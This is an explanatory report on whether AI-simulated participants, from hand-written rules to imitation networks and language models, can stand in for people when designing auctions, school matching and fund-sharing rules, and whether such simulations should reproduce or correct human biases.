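# AI simulations of human groups in mechanism design: whether to trust them and which biases they must preserve

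## What a mechanism designer asks of a simulated group

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for auctions, school admissions, shared funds and elections. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants do or report into an outcome, such as who gets an item and what they pay. Since the 1990s economists have designed mechanisms for actual use. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) mentions auctions of radio spectrum, the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs, systems for assigning pupils to public schools, and systems for swapping donated goods between food banks.

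Anyone who proposes a new rule has to guess how people will behave under it. To help them guess, some researchers now use simulated participants, programs that take people's places in a trial run of the mechanism. Many recent ones are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, though older and simpler kinds exist. Whether to trust such a trial run depends on how closely the programs have to resemble people, and in particular on whether they have to make the same mistakes people do.

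### A second-price auction with three bidders

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want the same painting. Each hands in a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ana would pay up to $40 for the painting, an amount economists call her value. If she wins, she gains $40 minus the price. Ben's value is $30 and Carla's is $20. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays Ben's bid of $30 and gains $10. Her own bid affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does.

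Because of that split, Ana cannot do better than bidding $40. Only the higher of the two rival bids matters to her, and she does not know it when she writes down her own. The table shows her gain from three possible bids.

| Higher rival bid | Ana bids $35 | Ana bids $40 | Ana bids $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $37 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | –$5 |
| $55 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

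No other bid beats $40 in any row. If she bids $35, she loses a painting that she could have had for $37. The only extra auctions she wins by bidding $50 are those in which the price is above what the painting is worth to her. Li works through the same cases for a bidder with the same $40 value, and the argument holds for any value and any rival bids. The auction is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that reporting truthfully is a best choice whatever the others do.

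People still bid above their values in second-price auctions. In the laboratory, experimenters assign each subject a value and pay the winner the difference between that value and the price, so they know what a truthful bid would be. When Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran these auctions with five bidders, they found that about two thirds of the bids were above value, and they gave two reasons. To find the best bid, a subject has to ask what she gains by winning with a bid above her value rather than a bid equal to it, and apparently few people think to ask this. Subjects also got little feedback that overbidding was a mistake, because a winner lost money only about one time in four and the rest of the time overbidding seemed to do no harm.

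Later work tried to identify the bidder's mistake more exactly. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, modelled a bidder who understands that a higher bid can bring both gains and losses, but who overrates the extra chance of winning or underrates the possible loss. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) describes a bidder who knows which rival bids she would beat, but believes only that the price she would then pay lies somewhere between the second-highest bid and her own. She misses that her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, and the argument for truthful bidding depends on this.

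### Sealed bids and rising prices

The auctioneer could instead sell the painting at a price that starts at zero and rises, with each bidder either staying in or leaving for good. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. If everyone leaves when the price reaches their value, Carla leaves at $20, Ben leaves at $30 and Ana wins at $30, as before. Choosing when to leave amounts to choosing a bid, so in theory the two auctions are equivalent.

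In practice, rising-price and sealed-bid auctions produce different results. Li recounts a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which the price equaled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76 percent of the rising-price auctions and in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an influential explanation. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, wherever a participant could depart from truthful play, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing. When the price is $25, Ana gets nothing if she leaves. If she stays, planning to leave at $40, the worst she can do is also get nothing, so she can see that staying is safe without considering Ben or Carla. At $41, she can see by the same reasoning that she should leave, since any win from then on would cost more than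 $40.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test. The worst result of bidding $40 is to win nothing, and the best result of bidding $50 is to win at a very low price. That comparison makes $50 look attractive, and Ana can find the mistake only by going through the rival bids case by case, as in the table. Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is strategy-proof, but some strategy-proof mechanisms, such as this auction, are not obviously strategy-proof.

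Economists disagree about how much of the advantage of rising prices this property explains. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) concluded from their experiment that there is "rather limited support" for this explanation. In one of their treatments, subjects submitted a sealed bid and then only watched as a rising price carried it out. That format is not obviously strategy-proof, yet *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting people bid on the clock removed a further 12 percent, which was not statistically significant.

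Zhang's preliminary explanation is that a rising price draws attention to comparisons between neighbouring bids. Suppose bids are in whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and you value an object at $3.50. Your best bid is $4. To compare it with $7, you have to think through three possible rival bids ($4, $5 and $6), but to compare it with $5, you need only one ($4). A chain of such small comparisons leads from any starting bid to the best one. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, put more weight on feedback and how the auctioneer presents it. On either account, the presentation of a rule can change behaviour while the incentives stay fixed, so a simulated bidder that responds only to incentives would not reproduce that change.

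### School places and shared funds

Two other settings recur in research on simulated groups. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) describes the version in which students do the applying. Each student submits a ranking of schools. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. The procedure stops when no school rejects anyone.

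Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah apply to three schools with one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's ranking | North | South | East |
| Eli's ranking | North | East | South |
| Farah's ranking | South | North | East |
| Priority at North | Farah | Eli | Dana |
| Priority at South | Dana | Farah | Eli |

Dana and Eli both apply to North, which holds Eli and rejects Dana. Dana then applies to South, where she has priority over Farah, so South drops Farah and holds Dana. Farah applies to North and displaces Eli, who takes the free seat at East. Dana ends up at South, Farah at North and Eli at East.

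Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the students. If Dana had guessed that North was out of reach and put South first to be safe, she would have gained nothing, because her rejection at North did not weaken her claim to South. If Eli had wanted East most, Dana would have won a seat at North with an honest list and missed it with the cautious one.

People also misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance. Li cites a survey in which 17 percent of applicants in the American medical match, which uses a variant of the procedure, said they had submitted an untruthful ranking. In Israel and Hungary, some applicants ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. A designer cannot always fix this with a simpler format, because no obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance exists for arbitrary school priorities.

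The other setting is the public goods game, a laboratory model of a shared fund. In a typical version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. A player therefore gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token she contributes, so if she cares only about her own earnings, she keeps everything, whatever the others do. If all four do this, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would each have had if everyone had contributed everything. Real groups usually contribute something. The designer wants to know how much, and whether a different multiplier or way of dividing the pot would change that amount.

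### Why theory is not enough, and why trials are expensive

A designer can use theory to work out which choice is best, but not to predict which mistakes people will make, how often, or how those mistakes will shift when the rule changes. Li gives several reasons to expect mistakes outside the laboratory as well. A new rule may look deceptively familiar, so people apply habits that suited another rule. Many people go through a school admission system only once, so they cannot learn from experience. People may also distrust the organiser's assurance that honesty is their best strategy, sometimes with good reason. The medical match once gave that assurance about an earlier procedure for which it was false, and Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions.

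The obvious remedy is to test the rule on paid volunteers, but this is expensive. Kagel and Levin's subjects earned an average of a little over $24 for a session of just under two hours. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with groups of four that paid participants about £10 for some 35 minutes. Of the 824 people who enrolled, 748 remained in the final sample, because a single dropout made a whole group unusable. Paying those 748 alone cost roughly £7,500, and the experiment compared only two versions of one task. Testing a dozen candidate rules would cost many times as much.

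Experiments also lag behind theory. In 2018, economists described an obviously strategy-proof way to run deferred acceptance for certain kinds of school priorities. Eight years later, Zhu and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had tested such a method on people or language models.

Simulation is far cheaper. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400, with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o playing over 5,000 bidders. The savings are useful only if simulated bidders' choices are informative about people's choices.

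### Three kinds of simulated participant

The oldest kind of simulated participant follows hand-written rules. A researcher writes down what the participant will do in each situation, usually as a condition and an action, such as "if the price is below value plus 10 percent, stay in; otherwise leave." The input is a handful of numbers, such as the value, the current price and the number of rivals, and the output is an action. Anyone can see from the rules why the participant acted as it did, but it makes only the errors that the researcher thought to include. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) adds that these programs cannot respond to events that the researcher did not foresee. Rewording the auction instructions would not change such a program's bids either, though it made a good deal of difference to people in the experiments on rising prices.

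A second kind is a neural network trained on recorded human choices. It takes a description of what a person could see when choosing, such as her tokens and what the others contributed in the last round, and outputs a probability for each action open to her. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the actions people actually took. In a simulation, the program draws an action at random according to the network's probabilities. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which errors people make, because the records contain them, but she does need records, which come from rules that people have already played. Centaur, a language model trained further on a large collection of choices from psychological experiments, applies the same idea on a larger scale.

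The third kind is a language model given a role, with text as both input and output. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, the prompt specified which bidder the model was playing, who its opponents were, how the auction worked, what the item was worth to that bidder and how to format the answer. The model returned a short plan followed by a bid. An ordinary program then read the bids and worked out the winner and the payment.

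Researchers differ in how much they tell the model about the person it simulates. Shah and colleagues told every bidder to maximise expected profit and gave it no age, sex or personality. Qian and colleagues matched each simulated participant to one human volunteer. They gave the model that person's demographic profile, survey answers and group discussion transcript, then asked it, for example, to score its willingness to lead and rank the candidates. Neither team trained the model on human choices in the task at hand, so any likeness to people had to come from the developer's training text, later tuning and the prompt. These sources can also give the model systematic tendencies that the people it stands for do not have, which this report calls model bias.

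### What counts as getting people right

Qian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment that are easy to confuse. Simulation alignment is how closely the behavior of simulated participants matches what people do, and outcome alignment is how closely it matches what would be best by a stated standard. A program that always bids $40 in Ana's place has perfect outcome alignment but, given how people bid, rather poor simulation alignment. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, groups elected a leader to carry out a task for them. A simulated group could elect the person the human group had elected or the person who was best at the task, and these were often different people. A designer needs simulation alignment to forecast how a rule will work among people.

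The designer still has to decide what the simulation should get right about people. An experiment by Georganas and colleagues illustrates this. They ran second-price auctions with values between 0 and 100, and in one set of sessions bids exceeded values by about 2.8 on average. Average overbidding rose to 7.5 when they announced that any loss would count for only a tenth of its size, and fell to 1.1 when they instead multiplied losses by 20. Neither change affects the best bid, because someone who bids her value never makes a loss, so standard theory predicts no difference.

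The figure of 2.8 is a level, the amount of overbidding under normal losses. The rise of 4.7 that followed the cut in losses is a treatment effect, the change in behaviour caused by a change in the rules or conditions. Suppose simulated bidders overbid by 10 under normal losses, by 15 under reduced losses and by 8 under heavy losses. Their levels would be wrong in all three conditions, but the designer could still use them to identify the condition with the least overbidding. Simulated bidders who overbid by 2.8 in every condition would match people exactly under normal losses but would not help the designer choose among the conditions.

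Shah and colleagues distinguish the size of bidders' errors, their direction, and how auction formats rank by error size. They think the ranking is what a designer comparing formats needs, though they grant that size and direction matter for revenue and efficiency. A government that has to budget for the proceeds of a spectrum sale, for example, needs to know how much revenue to expect.

Cognitive scientists use the same simulations to test explanations of how people think. A program that overbids as people do offers one possible explanation of overbidding, but there are usually others. The optimist described by Georganas and colleagues, who overrates her chances of winning, and the muddled bidder in *Failures of Contingent Thinking* could overbid by the same average amount for different reasons. Qian and colleagues warn that studies that look only at population-level results can hide such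 differences. A designer may not care which bidder she is dealing with, as long as she leaves the rule alone. If she adds a sentence to the instructions explaining that a bid determines who wins but not what the winner pays, the muddled bidder should improve, while the optimist may keep overbidding.

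## The case for keeping human bias: rules designed with imitated and with rational players

A designer can also have a computer program search for the rule, adjusting it repeatedly to suit how the simulated participants behave. If they never make the mistakes people make, the program won't adjust the rule for those mistakes, and the rule may fail as soon as people use it.

Much of the case for keeping human bias rests on *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company DeepMind that used a program to design rules for sharing money. The researchers ran the program once with simulated players that imitated people and once with players that pursued their own earnings, then asked people which of the two resulting rules they preferred. The imitators were small recurrent networks, neural networks that carry information over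 from earlier rounds. They were not language models and could only play this one game.

The team called its method Democratic AI because the program's goal was to win votes. Saetra (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objected that the method amounted to experimental economics with machine learning added. The objection is to the name, and the votes still show which rules the players liked.

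### One rich player and three poor ones

Each group of four played the public goods game, again with a multiplier of 1.6, but players could start with unequal amounts and the rule for dividing the fund could vary. In every round one player received 10 coins and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group.

Koster and colleagues tested the program's designs against three standard rules. An equal split gives everyone a quarter of the fund. A proportional rule pays each player 1.6 coins for every coin she put in. A relative rule, which political philosophers call liberal egalitarian, divides the fund according to what fraction of her endowment each player gave. A poor player who gives 2 coins out of 2 then gets as much as a rich one who gives 10 out of 10.

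Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 and everyone contributes everything. The 16 coins grow to 25.6. An equal split returns 6.4 to each player, so the rich player loses 3.6 coins and each poor player gains 4.4. The proportional rule returns 16 to the rich player and 3.2 to each poor one. The relative rule again returns 6.4 to everyone, because everyone gave the same fraction of their endowment. The table also shows each player's final coins if the rich player keeps her 10 while the others still contribute everything.

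| Rule | Rich player, if all contribute | Each poor player, if all contribute | Rich player, if she keeps her coins | Each poor player, if the rich player keeps her coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Proportional | 16 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Relative | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10 | 3.2 |

Three of the four voters are poor, so a designer who wants votes has a reason to pass the rich player's coins to them. This works only while the rich player keeps contributing. Under the equal split and the relative rule, she earns more by keeping her coins, and once she does, the poor players end up with half of what they had or less. How much the designer can take from her depends on how soon she notices and how strongly she reacts, and the payoffs alone are not enough to predict either.

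In an experiment with 756 people, the rich player's contributions fell over ten rounds under the equal split and rose under the proportional rule. Under the relative rule, poor players with 2 or 4 coins learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### From recorded play to a new rule

The researchers began by collecting human play. Roughly 4,000 people took part in pilot games under various rules and endowments.

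The researchers then trained the imitators on these games. After each round, a network received every player's endowment, contribution, contribution as a fraction of endowment, and payout. It then estimated how likely one particular player was to contribute each possible number of coins, from 0 to 10, in the next round. The researchers checked the predictions on 384 people whose games they had kept out of the training data.

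The researchers also had to model how the imitators would vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was her payout relative to her endowment. The researchers therefore added up this ratio over ten rounds under each rule and converted the difference between the two totals into a probability of voting for each rule. An imitator whose total was 1 higher under rule A than under rule B voted for A about 80 percent of the time.

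A second network served as the rule, using the endowments and contributions for the current round to set each player's share of the fund. The program simulated 512 games under this network and 512 under the relative rule, which had beaten the other hand-written rules in a tournament with imitators as players. It estimated the votes, adjusted the network slightly to win more of them, and repeated the process. After 10,000 steps it had simulated more than ten million games, far more than anyone could run with people.

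The researchers stopped adjusting the rule and tested it on new groups. Each group played ten practice rounds with an equal split and ten rounds under each of two competing rules, with the order balanced across groups. Nobody explained the competing rules, so players had to learn them from their payouts. The players then voted and played four more paid rounds under one of the two. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

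Finally, the researchers added the new games to the training data so they could retrain the imitators and repeat the search. They went through this cycle more than once before settling on a final rule.

### Votes against the standard rules

The final rule resembled the relative rule but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their endowment. It won 66.2 percent of the votes against the equal split (513 of 776), 60.8 percent against the proportional rule (450 of 740) and 54.5 percent against the relative rule (951 of 1,744).

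The published sample sizes are slightly inconsistent. Koster and colleagues give 2,508 participants for this experiment, fewer than the number of votes they report. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks the votes down by endowment, and its counts add up to 951 of 1,768 votes (53.8 percent) for the new rule over the relative rule. On either count the margin was small, and the new rule took only 47.4 percent of the vote where the poor players had 2 or 4 coins.

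In another experiment, the new rule competed with 61 people who divided the fund by hand. They had practised on the imitators and earned £2 for every vote they won. The new rule still received 62.4 percent of the votes.

So a rule designed entirely with simulated players can win among real ones. But these results do not show that the simulated players had to make human errors, because a rule designed with rational players might also have won.

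### Imitated against rational players

In Experiment 3, the researchers tested that possibility by building rational players without using any records of human contributions. Each player started by contributing a random amount, on average about half of its endowment. After every round, it shifted its contribution in the direction that would have earned it more in that round if the others' contributions had stayed the same. Some players adjusted faster than others, and all of them had complete information about how the rule worked.

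The researchers ran the same search with these rational players in place of the imitators. They let them vote by the formula derived from human votes, to avoid putting them at an unfair disadvantage. The two searches therefore differed only in how the simulated players contributed.

A new group of 736 people played under both rules, and 421 of them (57.2 percent) preferred the one trained on imitators. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on rational players paid out mainly to the poor players, and the rich player soon stopped contributing. This left everyone worse off, including the poor players. Total earnings were clearly lower than under the imitation-trained rule.

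This is strong evidence for keeping human bias. The researchers changed only one component of the simulation, and the search found a different policy, which drove away the player who supplied most of the money. A designer with only the rational simulation would have had no warning of this before trying the rule on people.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same group, raises a similar worry about the AI Economist. Other researchers built this program to design taxes for simulated workers who maximise their own welfare. Its marginal tax rates exceeded 50 percent at every income and reached 80 percent for people on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such rates, though that does not show they would work badly. An early trial with human volunteers gave unclear results.

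The preprint gives the votes in Experiment 3 for each set of endowments.

| Endowments | Votes for the imitation-trained rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 82 of 148 | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 74 of 144 | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 96 of 144 | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 98 of 152 | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71 of 148 | 47.9% |

When everyone started with 10 coins, there was no reliable difference between the two rules. Koster and colleagues infer that rational players may be a good enough model of people when the starting conditions are fair. At least in this game, then, the need for human data in the simulation depended on how the starting coins were divided.

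The other rows are harder to explain. The imitation-trained rule won 65.5 percent of the votes in the two moderately unequal conditions but only 53.4 percent in the two most unequal ones. If people voted against the rational-trained rule because it drove the rich player away, it should have lost most heavily where she held most of the coins. Perhaps a poor player with 2 coins still received a large payout relative to her endowment, even from a shrunken fund, and so voted for the rational-trained rule. The fall in earnings is well established, but why people voted as they did is less certain.

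### Which human trait made the difference

Experiment 3 shows that human data helped in this game, but not which human bias the simulation had to contain. The imitators copied everything about people's play at once and differed from the rational players in several ways.

One difference was that the rational players knew the rule exactly, while people had to work it out from their payouts over ten rounds. A perfectly rational person who hadn't been told the rule would have the same difficulty, so this difference is not a bias. Most rich players in the human games also gave none, half or all of their coins in the first round, whereas the rational players' opening contributions varied smoothly around half. The imitators could react to the whole history of a game, and they would have picked up any resentment of unfair treatment that affected how people contributed. Any of these traits, alone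 or combined, could have produced the better rule. To separate them, researchers would have to add them to the rational players one at a time.

The rational players were also a rather weak model of rationality. They considered only the current round and only small changes to their current behavior. A player who planned ahead might contribute more in early rounds to encourage the others, or might give nothing to see what happens. Koster and colleagues tried several learning speeds and starting levels, but the players were short-sighted in the same way every time.

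It is also doubtful that the behaviour that ruined the rule trained with rational players was a bias. The rich players stopped contributing to a fund that returned less than they put in, which was in their own interest. The simulation may have gone wrong because its players were poor at pursuing their own interests, rather than because real people are irrational.

Tacchetti and colleagues report a contrary result from the same kind of redistribution game. Another program trained its rule on simulated players that adapted quickly to each version, with a new set of players each time. The resulting rule encouraged contributions in the simulation and carried over to new groups of people playing for money. This suggests that a rule can sometimes transfer to people without being trained on imitators, provided the simulated players adapt in roughly the right way. As a compromise, the reviewers also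 suggest starting the search from the rule that would be best for rational players and then refining it with human data.

### Why a search finds the simulation's mistakes

Any simulation of people will be wrong somewhere. A rule that a designer wrote beforehand may happen to avoid those errors. A program that searches for the highest-scoring rule tends to choose one that benefits from them, because an error in a rule's favour raises its score just as a real improvement would.

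Suppose a hundred candidate rules would each win exactly 50 percent of real votes, and the simulation's forecasts are off by up to 10 points in either direction. The highest forecast will probably be close to 60 percent, but that rule will still win only 50. Here the designer is only disappointed, but if the simulation is badly wrong about some rules, she may pick one that does real harm.

The short-sighted rational player shows how that can happen. Take endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 again, and suppose a rule returns nothing for the rich player's first 5 coins and 1.1 coins for each coin after that. A simulated player who starts just above 5 coins gains a little from each extra coin she contributes, so she climbs to 10 and stays there, ending each round with 5.5 coins. She would have 10 if she contributed nothing, but she never discovers this because she only considers small changes. If the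 poor players also contribute everything, they share the remaining 20.1 coins and get 6.7 each, more than an equal split would give them.

Against such players, this rule looks like an excellent way to win votes. Among people, it would work only until the rich player tried a round without contributing, after which each poor player would get 3.2. The example is invented, and the rational-trained rule in Experiment 3 may have failed for another reason. But the program can find a rule like this just by keeping whatever adjustments raise the forecast.

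Imitators can have the same problem, because they have learned only from rules that people have already played. If no recorded rule ever paid a rich player less than 3 coins for contributing everything, the network has to extrapolate her response to 1 coin. If it predicts that she would keep contributing, the search will select a rule that takes her money. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their imitators faced payouts outside the range of the human records. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because finding a good rule requires a good model of people, but training that model requires data from people playing under the good rule.

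Fresh human data limits the damage because the imitators can be retrained on how people responded to the new rule. If rich players dropped to zero, the retrained imitators will tend to do so too, and the search will no longer favor rules that depend on rich players staying.

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) built a method around this cycle. They started from a random rule and collected data in seven rounds, from 1,656 people in all, for about $40,000. In each round, groups played two games under the same version of the rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only because people's choices varied, so the votes showed which results people liked. The researchers then retrained the imitators on all the data so far and improved the rule against copies of itself. New participants preferred the final version to a strong existing rule.

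The team also limited the search to 2,000 adjustments in each intermediate round and 10,000 in the last, because a longer search relies more heavily on the imitators' predictions about unfamiliar rules. Neither precaution removes the problem. New data mainly corrects predictions for rules similar to those people have just played, and the next search may move on to different rules. The final rule therefore still needs to be tested with people before anyone relies on it.

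### A shared pool that can run dry

The group later tried imitators on a harder problem. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave four players a common pool of 200 coins. In each round, a rule distributes coins from the pool, and each player keeps some and returns the rest. Returned coins grow by 40 percent, but the pool holds at most 200. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025).

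Suppose each of four players receives 50 coins from the pool. If each returns 36, the 144 coins grow to 201.6, which refills the pool, and everyone keeps 14. If the players return 14, 0, 0 and 28, the 42 coins grow to only 58.8, and the pool loses more than two thirds of its value in a single round.

Simple rules did badly here. When the rule divided the pool equally, some players lived off the others' returns, and only 5 percent of games lasted the full 40 rounds. Under a proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so she had nothing to return and could never rejoin the game. About 60 percent of these games lasted all 40 rounds, but none ended with all four players still active.

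The researchers trained imitators on 537 human games and had a program search for a rule that would maximise what players kept over the whole game. The rule it found shared coins more equally when the pool was full and was stricter when the pool ran low. Players who returned nothing usually lost their allocation for one to five rounds and then received a generous offer. The researchers tested the rule on 40 new groups and reported earnings about 150 percent higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple ones. Earnings were also spread more evenly.

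The study offers better evidence about the imitators than Democratic AI did. Games simulated with the imitators closely matched the human ones in total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. The researchers then wrote a simple formula to approximate the learned rule. It divided the pool almost entirely in proportion to past returns until the pool was nearly full, then moved to equal shares. The weight on equal shares was 1 with 200 coins in the pool, about 0.32 with 190 and 0.10 with 180. No imitator had trained on games under this formula, yet the simulations predicted that it would do about as well as the learned rule. In the next experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the two did not differ reliably in earnings.

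That is a successful forecast about a rule that people had not yet played under, which is what a designer needs from a simulation. However, the training games included some under an early prototype of the learned rule, which the formula was written to resemble, so the training data already covered a somewhat similar rule. The researchers had also chosen which versions of the imitators to use partly by their results, favouring those that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under a random one.

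The study's results strengthen the claim that imitators can forecast human behaviour under a moderately new rule. But none of its four experiments included a rule trained on rational players, so the results add nothing to the comparison in Experiment 3. A rational simulation might have found an equally good rule for the pool, or a much worse one.

The researchers then retrained the imitators on 990 games, including games under the better rules, and ran the search again. In a test with 80 groups per rule, players earned more under the new rule than under the simple formula. In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new rule and fell under the proportional one, so the new rule's advantage did not depend on players being unfamiliar with it.

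Players nevertheless preferred the simple formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. This may be partly because players under the formula had read how it worked, while those under the learned rule had read only what it aimed to achieve. The imitators could not have revealed this preference, because in this study the researchers had trained them to return coins but not to judge the rule.

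## The case for choosing by purpose: agents that copy human bias and agents that correct it

In the money-sharing games, players that imitated people led to a better rule than short-sighted rational players did, but Qian and colleagues think that whether simulated people should copy human errors depends on the purpose. In their view, a faithful simulation of a human group has to include the group's biases, while anyone who wants ideal outcomes has to accept agents that behave differently from people. They call a model that reproduces human bias a mirror and one that covers it up a mask. They suggest using mirrors for mechanism design and masks for mediation, where a group may want an agent to correct its biases.

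The aims of copying human bias and correcting it clearly conflict when a human group has passed over its best member. It is less obvious that actual models divide into those that copy bias (mirrors) and those that correct it (masks), or that a designer who wants ideal outcomes should simulate ideal people.

### An election on a life raft

Qian and colleagues based their leader election on Lost at Sea, a group exercise from the 1970s. Participants imagine being adrift on a raft with ten salvaged items and judge which would most help them survive. In earlier studies of groups that met in person, women were less likely than men to become leader, partly because they put themselves forward less and their peers supported them less.

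The 748 people in the new experiment met online in groups of four, each balanced between men and women (strictly, between people who had chosen "he/him" pronouns and people who had not). In 88 groups, members chose the name, picture and pronouns that others saw. In the other 99, each member appeared as a randomly assigned animal, such as Bear or Cat.

Everyone first answered five questions alone, each about which of two items was more useful. The group then discussed its answers by text chat, and each member rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing members became candidates, and the group chose between them by a ranked vote in which nobody could vote for themselves. The leader then answered five new questions, and the group's bonus depended on how many the leader got right. All four members answered the new questions too, so the researchers could see who would have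 made the best leader.

The researchers ran the simulated counterparts on three models in turn: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. These were the companies' latest small models in April 2025. Each agent's profile included the person's experience of leadership, their appetite for risk and whether they thought men or women made better leaders. The researchers prompted each agent to act as that person and to use no knowledge the person would lack. Running all the agents cost at most about $254.

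The agents answered the questions, volunteered and voted, but they read the transcript of the human group's discussion instead of holding their own, because in early trials the models had written conversations unlike any that people had. The experiment therefore tests how agents judge a human conversation, not what a group of agents would decide after talking among themselves.

### The optimal leader gap

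To measure how far a group fell short, Qian and colleagues define the optimal leader gap:

gap = score of the best member – score of the elected leader

Suppose Grace would answer all five of the leader's questions correctly, Hugo four, Ines three and Jack two. If the group elects Hugo, the gap is one point. The researchers count this gap as self-exclusion if Grace was not among the two most willing members, and as peer-exclusion if she was a candidate but the group preferred Hugo. Every gap is counted as one or the other, so average self-exclusion and average peer-exclusion add up to the average gap.

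The split is a little crude because it can count losses caused by the voters as self-exclusion. Suppose Grace does not stand, and the group elects Jack over Hugo. The gap is three points, and the definition counts all three as self-exclusion, although two of them were lost because the voters preferred Jack.

A gap by itself doesn't prove bias either. Someone guessing on five two-choice questions would score 2.5 on average, and people in the experiment averaged about 3.2. Luck must have strongly affected who scored highest, and even perfectly fair voters could not have predicted that luck.

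The evidence of bias comes from comparing men with women. In the named groups, men and women scored almost the same on the leader's questions, averaging 3.21 and 3.14. But men rated their willingness to lead at 6.67 on average and women at 5.47, and men won 57 of the 88 elections. In the pseudonymous groups, men won 54 of 99, which is not reliably different from half.

### Mirrors and masks

The table gives the main results for people and for each model. Qian and colleagues report the gap as a percentage. A group picking at random would match the human winner 25 percent of the time.

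| | Same winner as the human group (named) | Gap, named | Gap, pseudonymous | Men elected, named | Men elected, pseudonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 14.5% | 10.7% | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.6% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 57% | 73% |

Qian and colleagues class Gemini and GPT as mirrors and Claude as a mask. The case for calling Gemini a mirror is fairly good. Its agents elected the human group's choice much more often than chance, and their gap split in a similar way, with 4.3 points from self-exclusion and 6.4 from peer-exclusion, compared with 5.0 and 9.5 for people. But in more than half of the groups, Gemini's agents elected someone other than the human group's choice.

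GPT is harder to call a mirror. It matched the human winner slightly more often than Gemini did, but its named groups elected men and women equally often, so they did not reproduce the bias being studied, the tendency to elect too many men.

The agents' resemblance to the human groups also depended on their profiles. When the researchers removed the profiles from agents in the pseudonymous groups, the share of matching winners fell from 39 to 33 percent for Gemini, from 35 to 29 percent for GPT and from 37 to 22 percent for Claude. A designer who wants agents that behave like the participants therefore needs to know something about those participants.

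### Tied scores

Claude's gap is only 2 percent in large part because of tied scores, so it doesn't by itself show that voters ignored confidence and sex and picked the most competent member. When several members tie for best, electing any of them produces a gap of zero. At least one man and one woman shared the top score in 82 of the 88 named Claude groups, compared with 32 of the 88 human groups.

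The average scores give a rough idea of how large this effect was. Claude's agents averaged about 2.84 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with more than 0.9 for people. This pattern would arise if about five agents in six got three answers right and nearly all the rest got two. A leader chosen at random from such a group would score, on average, about a sixth of a point below the best member, or roughly 3 percent of the five available points. By the same rough calculation, choosing a leader at random from a group of people would leave a gap of nearly 20 percent. So Claude's groups would have had a small gap however they voted.

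Claude's leaders were not especially good either. The best agent in a typical Claude group got three answers right, slightly fewer than the average person. The researchers compared each simulated leader with the other agents in its group, so the gap does not show whether Claude's agents recognised the most competent human in the transcript. Testing that would require counting how often Claude elected the counterpart of the highest-scoring person, which their tables do not report.

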